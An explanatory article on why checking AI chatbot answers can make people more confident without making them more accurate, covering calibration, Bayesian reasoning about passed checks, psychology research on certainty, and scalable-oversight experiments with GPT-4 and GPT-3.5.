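# When checking AI output raises confidence without raising accuracy

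## What it means for checking to raise confidence but not accuracy

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly know that the answers can be wrong, and many check them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Checking may turn up a mistake, but it also changes how confident people feel, and it can leave them much more confident in their answers without making those answers right more often.

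Suppose a driver wants to contest a parking fine and asks a chatbot how long they have. The chatbot answers 28 days. The driver opens three web pages to check. One explains how to write an appeal, another lists the grounds councils accept, and the third warns that late appeals fail. Nothing on them conflicts with the chatbot's answer, and the driver, who was fairly sure before, now feels very sure. The real deadline is 14 days, but none of the pages gives a deadline, so reading them could not expose the mistake.

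### Checks, and how well they catch errors

Checking, or verification, is anything a person does to find out whether an AI output is right, such as searching, opening a source, running a test or rereading. The driver's check was a passed check, which is one where the person finds no error, whether or not there is one.

Confidence is how likely a person thinks an answer or piece of work is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing people a chatbot's answer and explanation and asking for the probability that the answer was correct. Accuracy is the share of final answers or judgements that are right, so a person who replaces the AI's answer is scored on the replacement.

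Two rates describe how good a check is. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags. If 30 outputs in 100 are wrong and a reviewer flags 12 of those 30, the detection rate is 40%. If the reviewer also flags 7 of the 70 right outputs, the false alarm rate is 10%. Either rate alone can mislead, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Researchers can measure these rates only if they know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant known errors in the AI's output.

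The vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) does the same and emphasizes cues, which are pieces of information that indicate a problem. The parking pages contained no cue about the deadline, so the driver's check had a detection rate of zero for that error, however carefully the driver read.

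People's confidence in their checking is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how well people vetted AI-generated answers with different kinds of supporting information. AI-written explanations made them worse at spotting wrong answers, but their confidence stayed high.

### Ten answers, before and after

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy.

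Suppose seven of ten AI answers are right. Before checking, a person gives each answer a 70% chance of being right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so overconfidence is zero. The person then checks all ten, finds nothing wrong and raises each estimate to 85%. Accuracy is still 70%, so overconfidence is now 15 percentage points.

That rise in confidence would mean something different if it had happened only on the right answers. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which confidence in the wrong answers falls. The person keeps all ten answers in every case, so accuracy stays at 70%.

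| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| After: up on all ten | 85% | 85% | 85% | 15 points | 0 points |
| After: up on the right answers only | 85% | 70% | 80.5% | 10.5 points | 15 points |
| After: up on right, down on wrong | 85% | 35% | 70% | 0 points | 50 points |

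Discrimination, in the last column, is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. When confidence rises only on the right answers, the person becomes overconfident by 10.5 points, but their ratings now distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If they had time to recheck only three answers, they would pick the three they were least sure of, which are the three wrong ones. When confidence rises on all ten, the ratings don't help them choose. A study that reports only average overconfidence can therefore make a useful check look harmful.

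The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The score is 0.21 before checking. It worsens to 0.23 if confidence rises on every answer, and improves to 0.16 if confidence rises only on the right answers. If confidence also falls on the wrong answers, the score improves to 0.05.

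Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, measures discrimination with the simple subtraction in the table. Steyvers and colleagues instead compute the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People in their experiment trusted an answer more when it came with a longer explanation, but the discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a phrase such as "I am sure". The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, and participants had no outside source to consult. Still, reading a longer explanation was enough to raise confidence without improving discrimination.

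Averages can hide errors in individual estimates. In the table's last row, overconfidence is zero because the person is too unsure of the right answers and too sure of the wrong ones, and the two errors cancel. Errors can also cancel across people. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 people predicted the results of American football games. On average, they got 60.6% right and estimated that they would get 58.7% right, but their individual estimates were off by an average of 15.7 points.

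### What people do with the answer

Reliance means using an AI output in one's own answer or work, and researchers measure it by what a person does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate it from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Self-reported reliance is what people say in a questionnaire about how far they depended on AI, and it need not match their behaviour. (Research on alarms has a narrower use of the word: for Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, reliance means holding back from action while the alarm is silent.)

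Appropriate reliance is accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, including 20.8% of all trials in which they overrode good advice. They relied on the AI appropriately in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting everything unread.

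The score can also rise because people agree with the AI more often, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. This happened between two of the interfaces in that experiment, where the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The total still improved because most of the advice was right.

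*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that grading people on "accept when right, reject when wrong" judges a decision by its outcome. It proposes judging the strategy instead, so that deferring to the AI is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, the driver may have been sensible to take the chatbot's word about the deadline, but it was still a mistake to treat the three pages as extra support for it.

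### Three claims that need different data

"Checking AI output makes people overconfident" can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

**Claim (a) is that checking itself raises confidence in wrong output.** To test this, researchers need confidence ratings of the same output before and after the check, and they need to know that the output was wrong. They can't pool right and wrong outputs, because a good check ought to raise confidence in the right ones. Ideally, a comparison group would spend the same time and give a second rating without checking, since people might grow surer just from thinking for longer. Experiments that record confidence before and after a check test the claim most directly. In one of these, reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), confidence rose after web research even on wrong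 answers. Experiments that give only some people a search engine or a source document provide less direct evidence, because not everyone uses what they get.

This worry predates AI. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a classic study in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. Their confidence grew substantially with each stage, while their accuracy grew only modestly. But more information does not always raise confidence. In the experiment in *The illusion of information adequacy*, people who had seen half of the relevant information were more confident in their recommendation than people who had seen all of it (0.71 against 0.65). When some of them then received the missing half, their confidence fell to 0.67. So claim (a) could well be true of only some checks.

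**Claim (b) is that having AI help raises confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.** Experiments on this claim randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare the two groups' confidence ratings and scored results. Participants don't have to check the AI's output. These experiments include most of the programming ones, such as the one on insecure code by Neil Perry and colleagues, and those in which AI supplies an answer or a judgement. If programmers with an AI assistant end up more confident in their code, the reason may be that they tested it, or just that it looked professional. A single confidence rating at the end can't distinguish these explanations, so such a result doesn't settle claim (a).

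**Claim (c): people overrate their ability to check.** This claim is about how well people think they can tell right output from wrong, not how confident they are in any one answer. Testing it requires comparing a person's estimate of how many errors they would catch with their measured detection rate. Surveys usually collect only the estimate. Fleming and Lau warn that when a single self-rating is far above a person's performance, it is impossible to tell whether they are unaware of their errors or just reluctant to give themselves a low mark.

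Double's study gives some reason to suspect that claim (c) is true. Double asked 179 people to rate statements such as "I know when I am performing well", and compared their ratings with how well their confidence tracked their accuracy on a dot-counting task and, for some participants, on reasoning puzzles. On many of the measures, people who rated their self-monitoring higher were worse at it. However, they were judging their own answers, not AI output.

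*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AI use. It asked students and staff at a German institute whether they thought their solutions to mathematical problems were correct and, separately, whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, more than 30 points below people's stated confidence in them. Yet people were about 14 points less confident that they could prove an answer than that it was correct, so they had some sense of the limits of their checking. The evidence is weak because the last wave had only 23 participants and there was no control group. Also, only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem answered the two confidence questions, so the 30-point gap may partly come from comparing different groups of people.

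None of the three claims implies another. People can become more confident from having AI help even if they never check its output. Someone who badly overestimates their ability to spot errors may have done so long before chatbots existed. Court cases over invented citations do not settle any of the three claims, because nobody measured the lawyers' confidence before and after checking.

### Why it matters

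Someone who doubts a wrong answer may still correct it. People look for more information when evidence is ambiguous and their confidence is low, according to the research summarised in *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Attitudes towards Vaccination Impact Vaccinal Decision*. Someone who feels sure stops looking. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, and some said they checked at first but did so less as they came to trust the tool. People with either habit can miss an error that looks plausible.

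Organisations count "a human checked it" as a safeguard. One respondent in the same survey wrote that company policy requires a check of every AI response. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime it covers relies on, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. But a sign-off shows that somebody looked without showing what share of the errors they caught. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a human to automated decisions "does not inherently ensure better outcomes". It added that both the organisations that deploy a system and the people it affects may wrongly assume that operators will catch whatever goes wrong. It cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from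 an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

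## How much confidence a check should add, and why people add more

A check that finds no error is evidence that the answer is right, but often weak evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate (the share of wrong answers that the check flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of right answers that it flags). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses these two rates to give how much confidence a check that finds no error should add.

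### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a person checks 1,000 AI answers, of which 750 are right and 250 are wrong. The check flags 40% of the wrong answers, which is 100 of them, and 10% of the right ones, which is 75. Of the 825 answers that pass, 675 are right, so a passing answer has about an 82% chance of being right. Of the 175 flagged answers, 75 are right, or about 43%.

Someone who gave every answer a 75% chance of being right beforehand should therefore raise that estimate by about 7 percentage points after a pass and lower it by about 32 after a flag. A pass adds little confidence because 60% of wrong answers pass, compared with 90% of right ones. A flag is stronger evidence because it is four times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one.

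Over the whole set, the rises and falls in confidence cancel out. With 825 answers at 82% and 175 at 43%, mean confidence is still 75%, the same as the share of answers that are right. Checking separates safer answers from riskier ones, but accuracy doesn't improve until the person corrects something.

The same calculation is shorter using odds. A 75% chance that the answer is right means odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the check's result if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. For a pass, the ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 1, which is 82%. For a flag, the ratio is 10% divided by 40%, or one quarter, so the odds become 0.75 to 1, which is 43%.

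If a check flags right and wrong answers equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass should not change confidence in the answer. The driver who read three web pages about parking appeals ran a check like this. None of the pages gave a deadline, so they would have looked the same whether it was 28 days or 14. Similarly, passing tests that cannot reveal security flaws should not make a programmer more confident that a program is secure, although the tests may be good evidence that it works.

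The table keeps the starting confidence at 75% and the false alarm rate at 10%, and varies the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a flag | Average confidence in wrong answers after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | 82% | 43% | 66% |
| 70% | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| 90% | 96% | 25% | 32% |

Someone whose confidence rises from 75% to 90% after an answer passes a check is assuming that the check catches about 70% of errors, though hardly anyone knows their own detection rate. Comparing a quotation with the original document may catch that many, but rereading the answer and finding that it sounds right is very unlikely to.

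### What should happen to confidence in wrong answers

In the example, 150 of the 250 wrong answers (60%) pass the check. A person who weighs the evidence perfectly will go from 75% to 82% confident in each of those 150, because the check revealed no problem with them. So it is not in itself irrational to grow surer of a wrong answer after checking it, or even of most wrong answers.

A stricter test is to average confidence over all the wrong answers, including those the check flagged. Confidence should be 82% for the 150 wrong answers that passed and 43% for the 100 that were flagged, an average of about 66%. Checking should therefore lower average confidence in wrong answers by about 9 points, from 75%, and raise it in right answers from 75% to about 78%. If a group's average confidence in wrong answers rises after checking, the group is probably giving passes too much weight or flags too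 little. Someone who adjusted correctly for every pass but ignored every flag would average 79% confidence in the wrong answers.

Average confidence in wrong answers should also fall for people who don't start at 75%. With the same check, it should drop from 50% to 44%, or from 95% to about 91%. The size of the fall depends on the starting point, which makes it awkward to average over people who start at different levels. Researchers can avoid this problem by using log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer is right. On this scale, 50% is 0, 75% is 1.10 and 95% is 2.94. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the check's result, so a given result changes everyone's log odds by the same amount. In the example, a pass adds 0.41 and a flag subtracts 1.39.

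On wrong answers, the expected change is each of those movements weighted by how often it happens:

0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31

This number is the negative of a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here the two distributions are the check's results on wrong answers (60% passes, 40% flags) and on right answers (90% passes, 10% flags). Each result has a probability on wrong answers and a probability on right answers. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, weighted by how often each result occurs on wrong answers. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, as they are for the useless check.

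The divergence can never be negative. If a result has probability w on a wrong answer and r on a right one, the expected change in log odds on wrong answers is the sum of w × ln(r/w) over all possible results. The logarithm of any positive number is at most that number minus one, so each term is at most w × (r/w − 1) = r − w. The values of w and r each add up to 1 across all results, so the sum is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Checking therefore cannot raise the average log odds of wrong answers for anyone who weighs the evidence correctly. This holds for checks with any number of possible results, such as "contradicted", "supported" and "no information found", and for any starting belief short of certainty.

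### When the test misleads

Real ratings can break this rule even when nobody has reasoned badly. People round their ratings and would rarely give exactly the same one twice. This noise averages out over many ratings unless researchers select answers by their first rating, because answers with unusually low first ratings tend to get higher second ones even without a check in between. Log odds also magnify small differences near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% is a bigger change in log odds than going from 50% to 66%. A rating of 100% has infinite log odds, so researchers have to cap extreme ratings, and the result can depend on the cap they choose.

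The choice of wrong answers matters more. Suppose people are used to errors that their check catches 40% of the time, and they weigh passes and flags accordingly. A researcher then gives them errors chosen to be subtle, which the check catches only 5% of the time. Nearly all of these errors pass, and average confidence in them rises from 75% to 80%, even though these people interpret the check correctly for AI answers in general. Including an unusually large number of wrong answers doesn't cause this problem, because the test uses only the wrong answers and works for any starting belief.

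A first rating that is too low can also produce a rise. Someone may say 50% because they have barely thought about the question, when on reflection they would have said 75%. If they then check a set of wrong answers, weigh everything correctly and end at an average of 66%, the record shows a rise of 16 points. But the rule applies to the change from 75%, the belief they reasoned from, which was never recorded. A comparison group that rates twice without checking would reveal this.

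The confidence ratings before and after a check also have to be about the same answer. A person who finds a mistake, corrects it and then reports 90% confidence is rating the corrected answer, and can reasonably be more confident in it than in the original.

The test can also let bad reasoning through. Suppose a person believes that their check catches 80% of errors when it catches 40%. Their confidence rises to 93% after a pass and falls to 27% after a flag. Because they overreact to both, their average confidence in wrong answers falls to 67%, almost exactly what it would be if they knew the check's true catch rate. But their mean confidence over all 1,000 answers is now 82%, and only 75% of the answers are right, so overrating their ability to check has made them overconfident in the answers. The log-odds version of the test does detect the mistake, because their average change on wrong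 answers is slightly positive, at 0.07, but noisy ratings could easily hide such a small signal.

### Confidence that grows with the amount of information

Psychologists were studying how confidence can exceed the evidence for it long before people began checking AI output. The best-known demonstration is Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study, in which clinicians judged a single patient in stages. The 32 participants read the case study in four parts. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, confidence and accuracy were fairly close at first, but the gap between them grew as people read on. By the end of the fourth part, more than 90% of the participants were overconfident, although their accuracy had not risen significantly. In Bayesian terms, they treated each new part of the file as evidence for their judgements when it did little to distinguish right judgements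 from wrong ones.

*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on how certain people feel about their opinions, cites a 2008 study by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie in which confidence rose with the amount of information available, even when the information did not affect accuracy. The review attributes this to people asking themselves whether they have enough to go on, since more information feels more complete. A person who has opened five web pages may feel that little is left to discover, whatever the pages contained.

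A recent experiment gave weaker evidence for Oskamp's pattern. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, 86 American undergraduates diagnosed illnesses from symptoms that arrived in three stages, choosing from four options at each stage. Mean overconfidence rose from 15 points to 19 and then 21, but the increase was not statistically significant. Access to a sheet of diseases and symptoms made a much clearer difference. By the last stage, overconfidence was 37 points in the group that had the sheet for five minutes before it was taken away, 23 points in the group that never saw it, and 3 points in the group that kept it throughout.

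In a second experiment, participants could ask for more symptoms after their first diagnosis. The five-minute group did so 42% of the time, compared with 60% for each of the other groups. So a quick look at relevant material left people more confident and less likely to ask for more information, while having the material at hand during the diagnosis kept their confidence close to their accuracy. That is a reason to judge an AI answer with the source open, rather than from memory after skimming the source, though the students were diagnosing invented patients and not checking anyone's answers.

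### When more information lowers confidence

Receiving more information does not by itself make people more confident. *The illusion of information adequacy* reports an experiment with 1,261 people in the United States. They read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. The comparison group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

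People who had read only one side rated their information just as adequate as did those who had read both. They were also more confident, but those who then read the arguments they had missed became less sure. The groups that had read opposite sides had made very different recommendations about merging, but after the second article they recommended it about as often as the people who had read both sides from the start.

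The result probably differs from Oskamp's because the second article consisted entirely of arguments for the other side, so it worked like a check that flags a problem. Oskamp's participants got more detail about the same patient, which they could fit to the view they already held. If that is right, a check inflates confidence mainly when it adds material that sounds relevant and doesn't conflict with the answer. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the researchers had not planned the confidence comparisons in advance. Also, a recommendation about an imaginary school has no right answer, so nobody can tell which group's confidence was better justified.

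### Taking "I found nothing against it" as support

People often trust an answer more after looking for faults and finding none. This is justified only if the search could have found a fault. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes a 2004 study in which Rucker and Petty used an advertisement to test how such a search affects certainty. Among people whom the advertisement persuaded, those who had tried to think of its negative aspects were more certain of their new opinion than those who had considered only the positive ones. Having looked for objections and still been persuaded seemed to them a good reason to trust the opinion.

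People can feel they have tested a view without really testing it. In a 2002 experiment by Tormala and Petty, all participants argued against the same message, but some were told its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Everyone resisted the message, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original opinion. Resisting stronger arguments should justify more confidence, but these arguments differed only in how they were described. Someone who believes a web search is a hard test of an AI answer could likewise become too confident after a search that had no chance of exposing the error.

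People can also miss that a source omits the point they are checking. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) gave people information about a bicycle that left out one of its features. People who had earlier been prompted to think about that feature were less certain of their opinion than those who hadn't. Without a prompt, people often overlook such gaps, and the review names this as one cause of consumers' overconfidence. The driver might have avoided the mistake by writing down "What is the deadline?" before opening the three pages, then noticing that none of them answered it.

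### Feeling that one has thought hard

Putting in effort can make people more certain even when they find nothing. Jamie Barden and Richard Petty showed in 2008 that people who believe they have thought carefully about an issue become more certain of their opinion, whether or not they have. Moreno, Requero and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes and attitude certainty guiding pro-social behaviour*, call the underlying rule of thumb the thoughtfulness heuristic: if I have thought about this a lot, I must be right.

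Barden and Petty changed how deeply people felt they had thought without changing how deeply they actually had. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) illustrates how this can be done, using a method adapted from theirs. Students read a message, took a ten-question quiz on it and received a false score. Some were told they had got two more questions right than the average student, which implied that they had thought deeply, and others that they had got two fewer. In Barden and Petty's own studies, on new university policies, people who believed they had thought more were more certain of their views, and their intentions to act matched those views more closely.

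They also found that measured and perceived thinking correlated at between 0.30 and 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A person who feels they checked an answer thoroughly has probably thought more about it than someone who feels they skimmed it. But the relation is loose, and effort only helps if the check can expose the error at all. The driver could have read the parking pages ten times without finding the error.

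Tiredness may add to the same illusion. In *The Effect of Regulatory Depletion on Attitude Certainty*, Wan, Rucker and colleagues asked 54 students in Hong Kong to write down their thoughts for six minutes. Half had to avoid thinking of a white bear, which is tiring. All then spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement for a snack. The two groups liked the snack about equally, but the tired students were more certain of their opinion, at 5.98 on a nine-point scale against 4.88. Among students who liked the snack, 83% of the tired ones bought a packet, compared with 55% of the others. Wan and colleagues argue that the tired students took their fatigue as a sign that they had read carefully. If so, a reviewer at the end of a long day of checking AI output might feel most confident when they are catching the fewest errors. The effect on certainty held in all three experiments, each with a different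 product, but they tested opinions of advertised products, not the checking of answers.

The wider evidence on perceived thinking is mixed. Moreno and colleagues extended the effect from intentions to behaviour. For example, students' decisions about enrolling in a real mentoring programme matched their attitudes more closely when they believed they had thought hard. In two studies, Lindenberger found no clear evidence that perceived thinking makes people harder to persuade, and the effects in the second study were slightly opposite to the prediction. The manipulations may have been too weak. Resistance to persuasion also differs from certainty, so these null results don't directly contradict Barden and Petty.

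These studies of feeling thorough, like those of searching for faults, all concern opinions about policies, products and people. An opinion about a snack cannot be wrong in the way that a belief about a parking deadline can. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* notes that overconfidence has a much less clear meaning for opinions than for facts. The experiments show that certainty can rise without better evidence, but they don't show how far this takes people from the truth when they check a factual answer.

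### Counting the same source more than once

Suppose the person in the worked example checks an answer against three websites, and all three agree with it. Each site catches 40% of errors and wrongly contradicts 10% of right answers. If the sites are independent, each agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5. Three agreements raise the odds from 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so confidence should rise from 75% to 91%. But if two of the sites copied the third, they were bound to agree with it, so confidence should rise only to 82%. Treating the copies as independent adds 9 percentage points that the evidence does not support, and the gap widens with each further copy until the person feels almost certain.

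Agreement makes people feel surer. In a 2007 experiment by Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, undergraduates gave their opinion of a university policy and then heard that either a majority or a minority of students agreed with them. Those told they were in the majority became more certain. This is reasonable if the other students had made up their own minds, but much less so if they had all repeated one another. The experiment didn't compare independent opinions with copied ones, so it doesn't show whether people allow for the difference.

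Copying is easy to miss when the answer comes from a chatbot. A person may open the page the chatbot drew on and find the same claim there. The match is good evidence that the chatbot reported the page correctly but poor evidence that the claim is true, since any mistake on the page will appear in both places.

### What researchers have tried with AI output

The idea that more material brings more confidence has had the most direct tests with AI. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer chatbot explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues found that confidence rose after web research even on wrong answers, and Kevin Aslett and colleagues have studied how online searching affects belief in false news, a similar task without AI. These experiments fit the idea but don't isolate the effect of the amount of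 material. Someone who grows surer after a web search may be responding to the number of pages, the absence of any contradiction, the effort of searching or the repetition of one claim across several pages, and confidence ratings taken before and after the search can't distinguish these causes.

The experiments that separate these causes used advertisements, campus policies and similar material, and researchers do not seem to have repeated them with AI answers. One simple test would be to tell randomly chosen participants that their check had been unusually thorough, and see whether the feeling of thoroughness alone makes them surer of a wrong answer.

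## Experiments that record confidence before and after a check

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether checking makes people more confident in wrong AI answers. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

### Sixteen hours of research each

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions were split equally among contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For one question, the freelancers had to pick the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two that differed in a single verb.

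For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read the answer and reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and moved the slider again. Finally, they searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a last rating. The instructions included a warning that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

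Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, the suggested checks included looking up the exact meaning of each verb.

After about 16 hours of research each, people with the guidance got 73% of their answers right, and people without it got 74%. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the AI gave. Both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, after the research than before it.

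### How much surer they became

Recchia and colleagues show the rise on wrong answers in a graph, and the averages they report allow a rough estimate of its size. Among people without guidance, the log odds of the correct option rose by 1.17 between the first rating and the last, averaged over all 48 questions. People also moved 0.72 further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Let w be the movement towards a wrong answer, so that the movement towards a right one is w + 0.72. On a question the AI got wrong, moving towards its answer means moving away from the correct option. With three-quarters of the AI's answers right:

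0.75 × (w + 0.72) − 0.25 × w = 1.17

This gives a w of about 1.26, which would raise someone's confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 78%. The movement towards right answers is 1.98, which would raise confidence in a right answer from 50% to 88%.

Part of that movement happened when people read the AI's answer, before they checked it. In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues compare the second rating with the third to isolate the effect of the research. Between those ratings, the odds on the correct option slightly more than doubled, a rise of 0.77 in log odds. If the AI's right and wrong answers were equally persuasive on first reading, research accounts for about 0.47 log odds of the movement towards wrong answers, enough to raise someone's confidence in one from 69% to 78%. The exact share depends on that assumption, but the graph shows a rise in both groups.

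If people weigh evidence correctly, their average log odds on wrong answers should fall after a check. Here they rose, so the experiment fails the log-odds test. The researchers had planned to compare the groups with and without guidance, but had not planned this analysis.

On the same assumption, however, the research moved people towards right answers by about 1.19, more than twice as far as towards wrong ones. Their final ratings therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than their ratings before the search did, but on average the research did not make people doubt wrong answers.

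Neither version of the paper reports accuracy at the second rating, so it is unclear whether people kept most of the AI's answers, or corrected some of its mistakes and changed a similar number of right answers to wrong ones.

If anything, the guidance made things slightly worse. Both groups moved equally far towards wrong answers, but people with guidance moved less far towards right ones. Experts in each subject reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. They judged that only 39% of the suggestions, and only 55% of those marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

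### Bias, or a weak check?

Participants also explained their reasoning in writing. Recchia and colleagues found a common theme in which people grew more confident when their research turned up nothing that contradicted the AI. One participant, who had become surer of a wrong answer about evidence law, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another, after finding nothing that disputed the AI, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The researchers chose these comments as clear examples and did not count how many people reasoned this way.

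The paper attributes the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. On this view, people expected the AI's answer to be right and grew more confident whenever they came across support for any part of it.

The best evidence for this comes from an extra group of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They got 73% right, so web research alone was about as accurate as the AI alone. Two sources that are each right about three-quarters of the time should do better together, unless they tend to be wrong on the same questions. People who had both got 74%, as one would expect if seeing the AI's answer first stopped them from getting independent information from their search. But the extra group had only ten people, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the true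 average could easily be several points higher or lower. The researchers also recruited this group separately, so the comparison is not randomised.

A simpler explanation is that the check was weak and people did not realise it. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into Google. A search would mostly have returned background reading that fits either option. People who expected 20 minutes of research to expose a mistake would have taken finding none as good evidence that the AI was right, even if they searched and read without favouring it. The written comments fit this explanation at least as well as they fit confirmation bias, because they describe people who looked for a contradiction and gave too much weight to not finding one.

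The second rating may also have been too low. People gave it right after reading the AI's answer, knowing they were about to research the question, and may have held back. One participant who couldn't make sense of the legal material leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a sensible reason to be fairly confident, but it was just as true before the search, and some people may have relied on it only when they had to commit themselves. The experiment had no group that rated again without searching, which would have shown how much this mattered.

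Laziness is a less likely explanation. Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, they paid participants a flat fee and told anyone who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. That instruction could itself inflate confidence, since an answer with a wrong conclusion can still contain many true statements. In the second wave, they dropped the instruction and paid a $15 bonus for each right answer, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

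People became surer of wrong answers while trying to check them, even when they had money at stake. It remains unclear whether they were biased or only overestimated what their search could reveal. A biased reader might benefit from doing the research before seeing the AI's answer, while someone with a weak check needs a better source.

The setting also limits how far the result applies. Few of the participants had any background in law or medicine, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the effect may be smaller where checking is easier, for instance when the checkers are experts. The AI was also an old model. A current one would get more of these questions right, which would justify more initial confidence, but its remaining errors might be harder for a non-expert to find.

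### Questioning the AI instead of searching

In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four questions on similar subjects with the help of GPT-3.5. Participants could check the model's answers only by talking to it, and the researchers suggested ways to expose wrong answers, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question. Each person got three questions that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand, and one that it had not.

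After the conversation, people's log odds moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. In this experiment, people gave their first rating before they heard anything from the AI, so the figures combine the effects of learning its answer and questioning it. Final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the 75% that the model achieved alone.

Still, people chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from separate facts, or both. This suggests that cross-examination can expose errors, at least with a model as inconsistent as GPT-3.5, but it would be less useful against a model that is consistently wrong.

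Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, at 73% against 69%. Their Brier scores were worse, because the other group mostly deferred to the AI with high confidence, and the AI was usually right. A habit that protects people from an AI's errors can therefore worsen their Brier scores when errors are uncommon.

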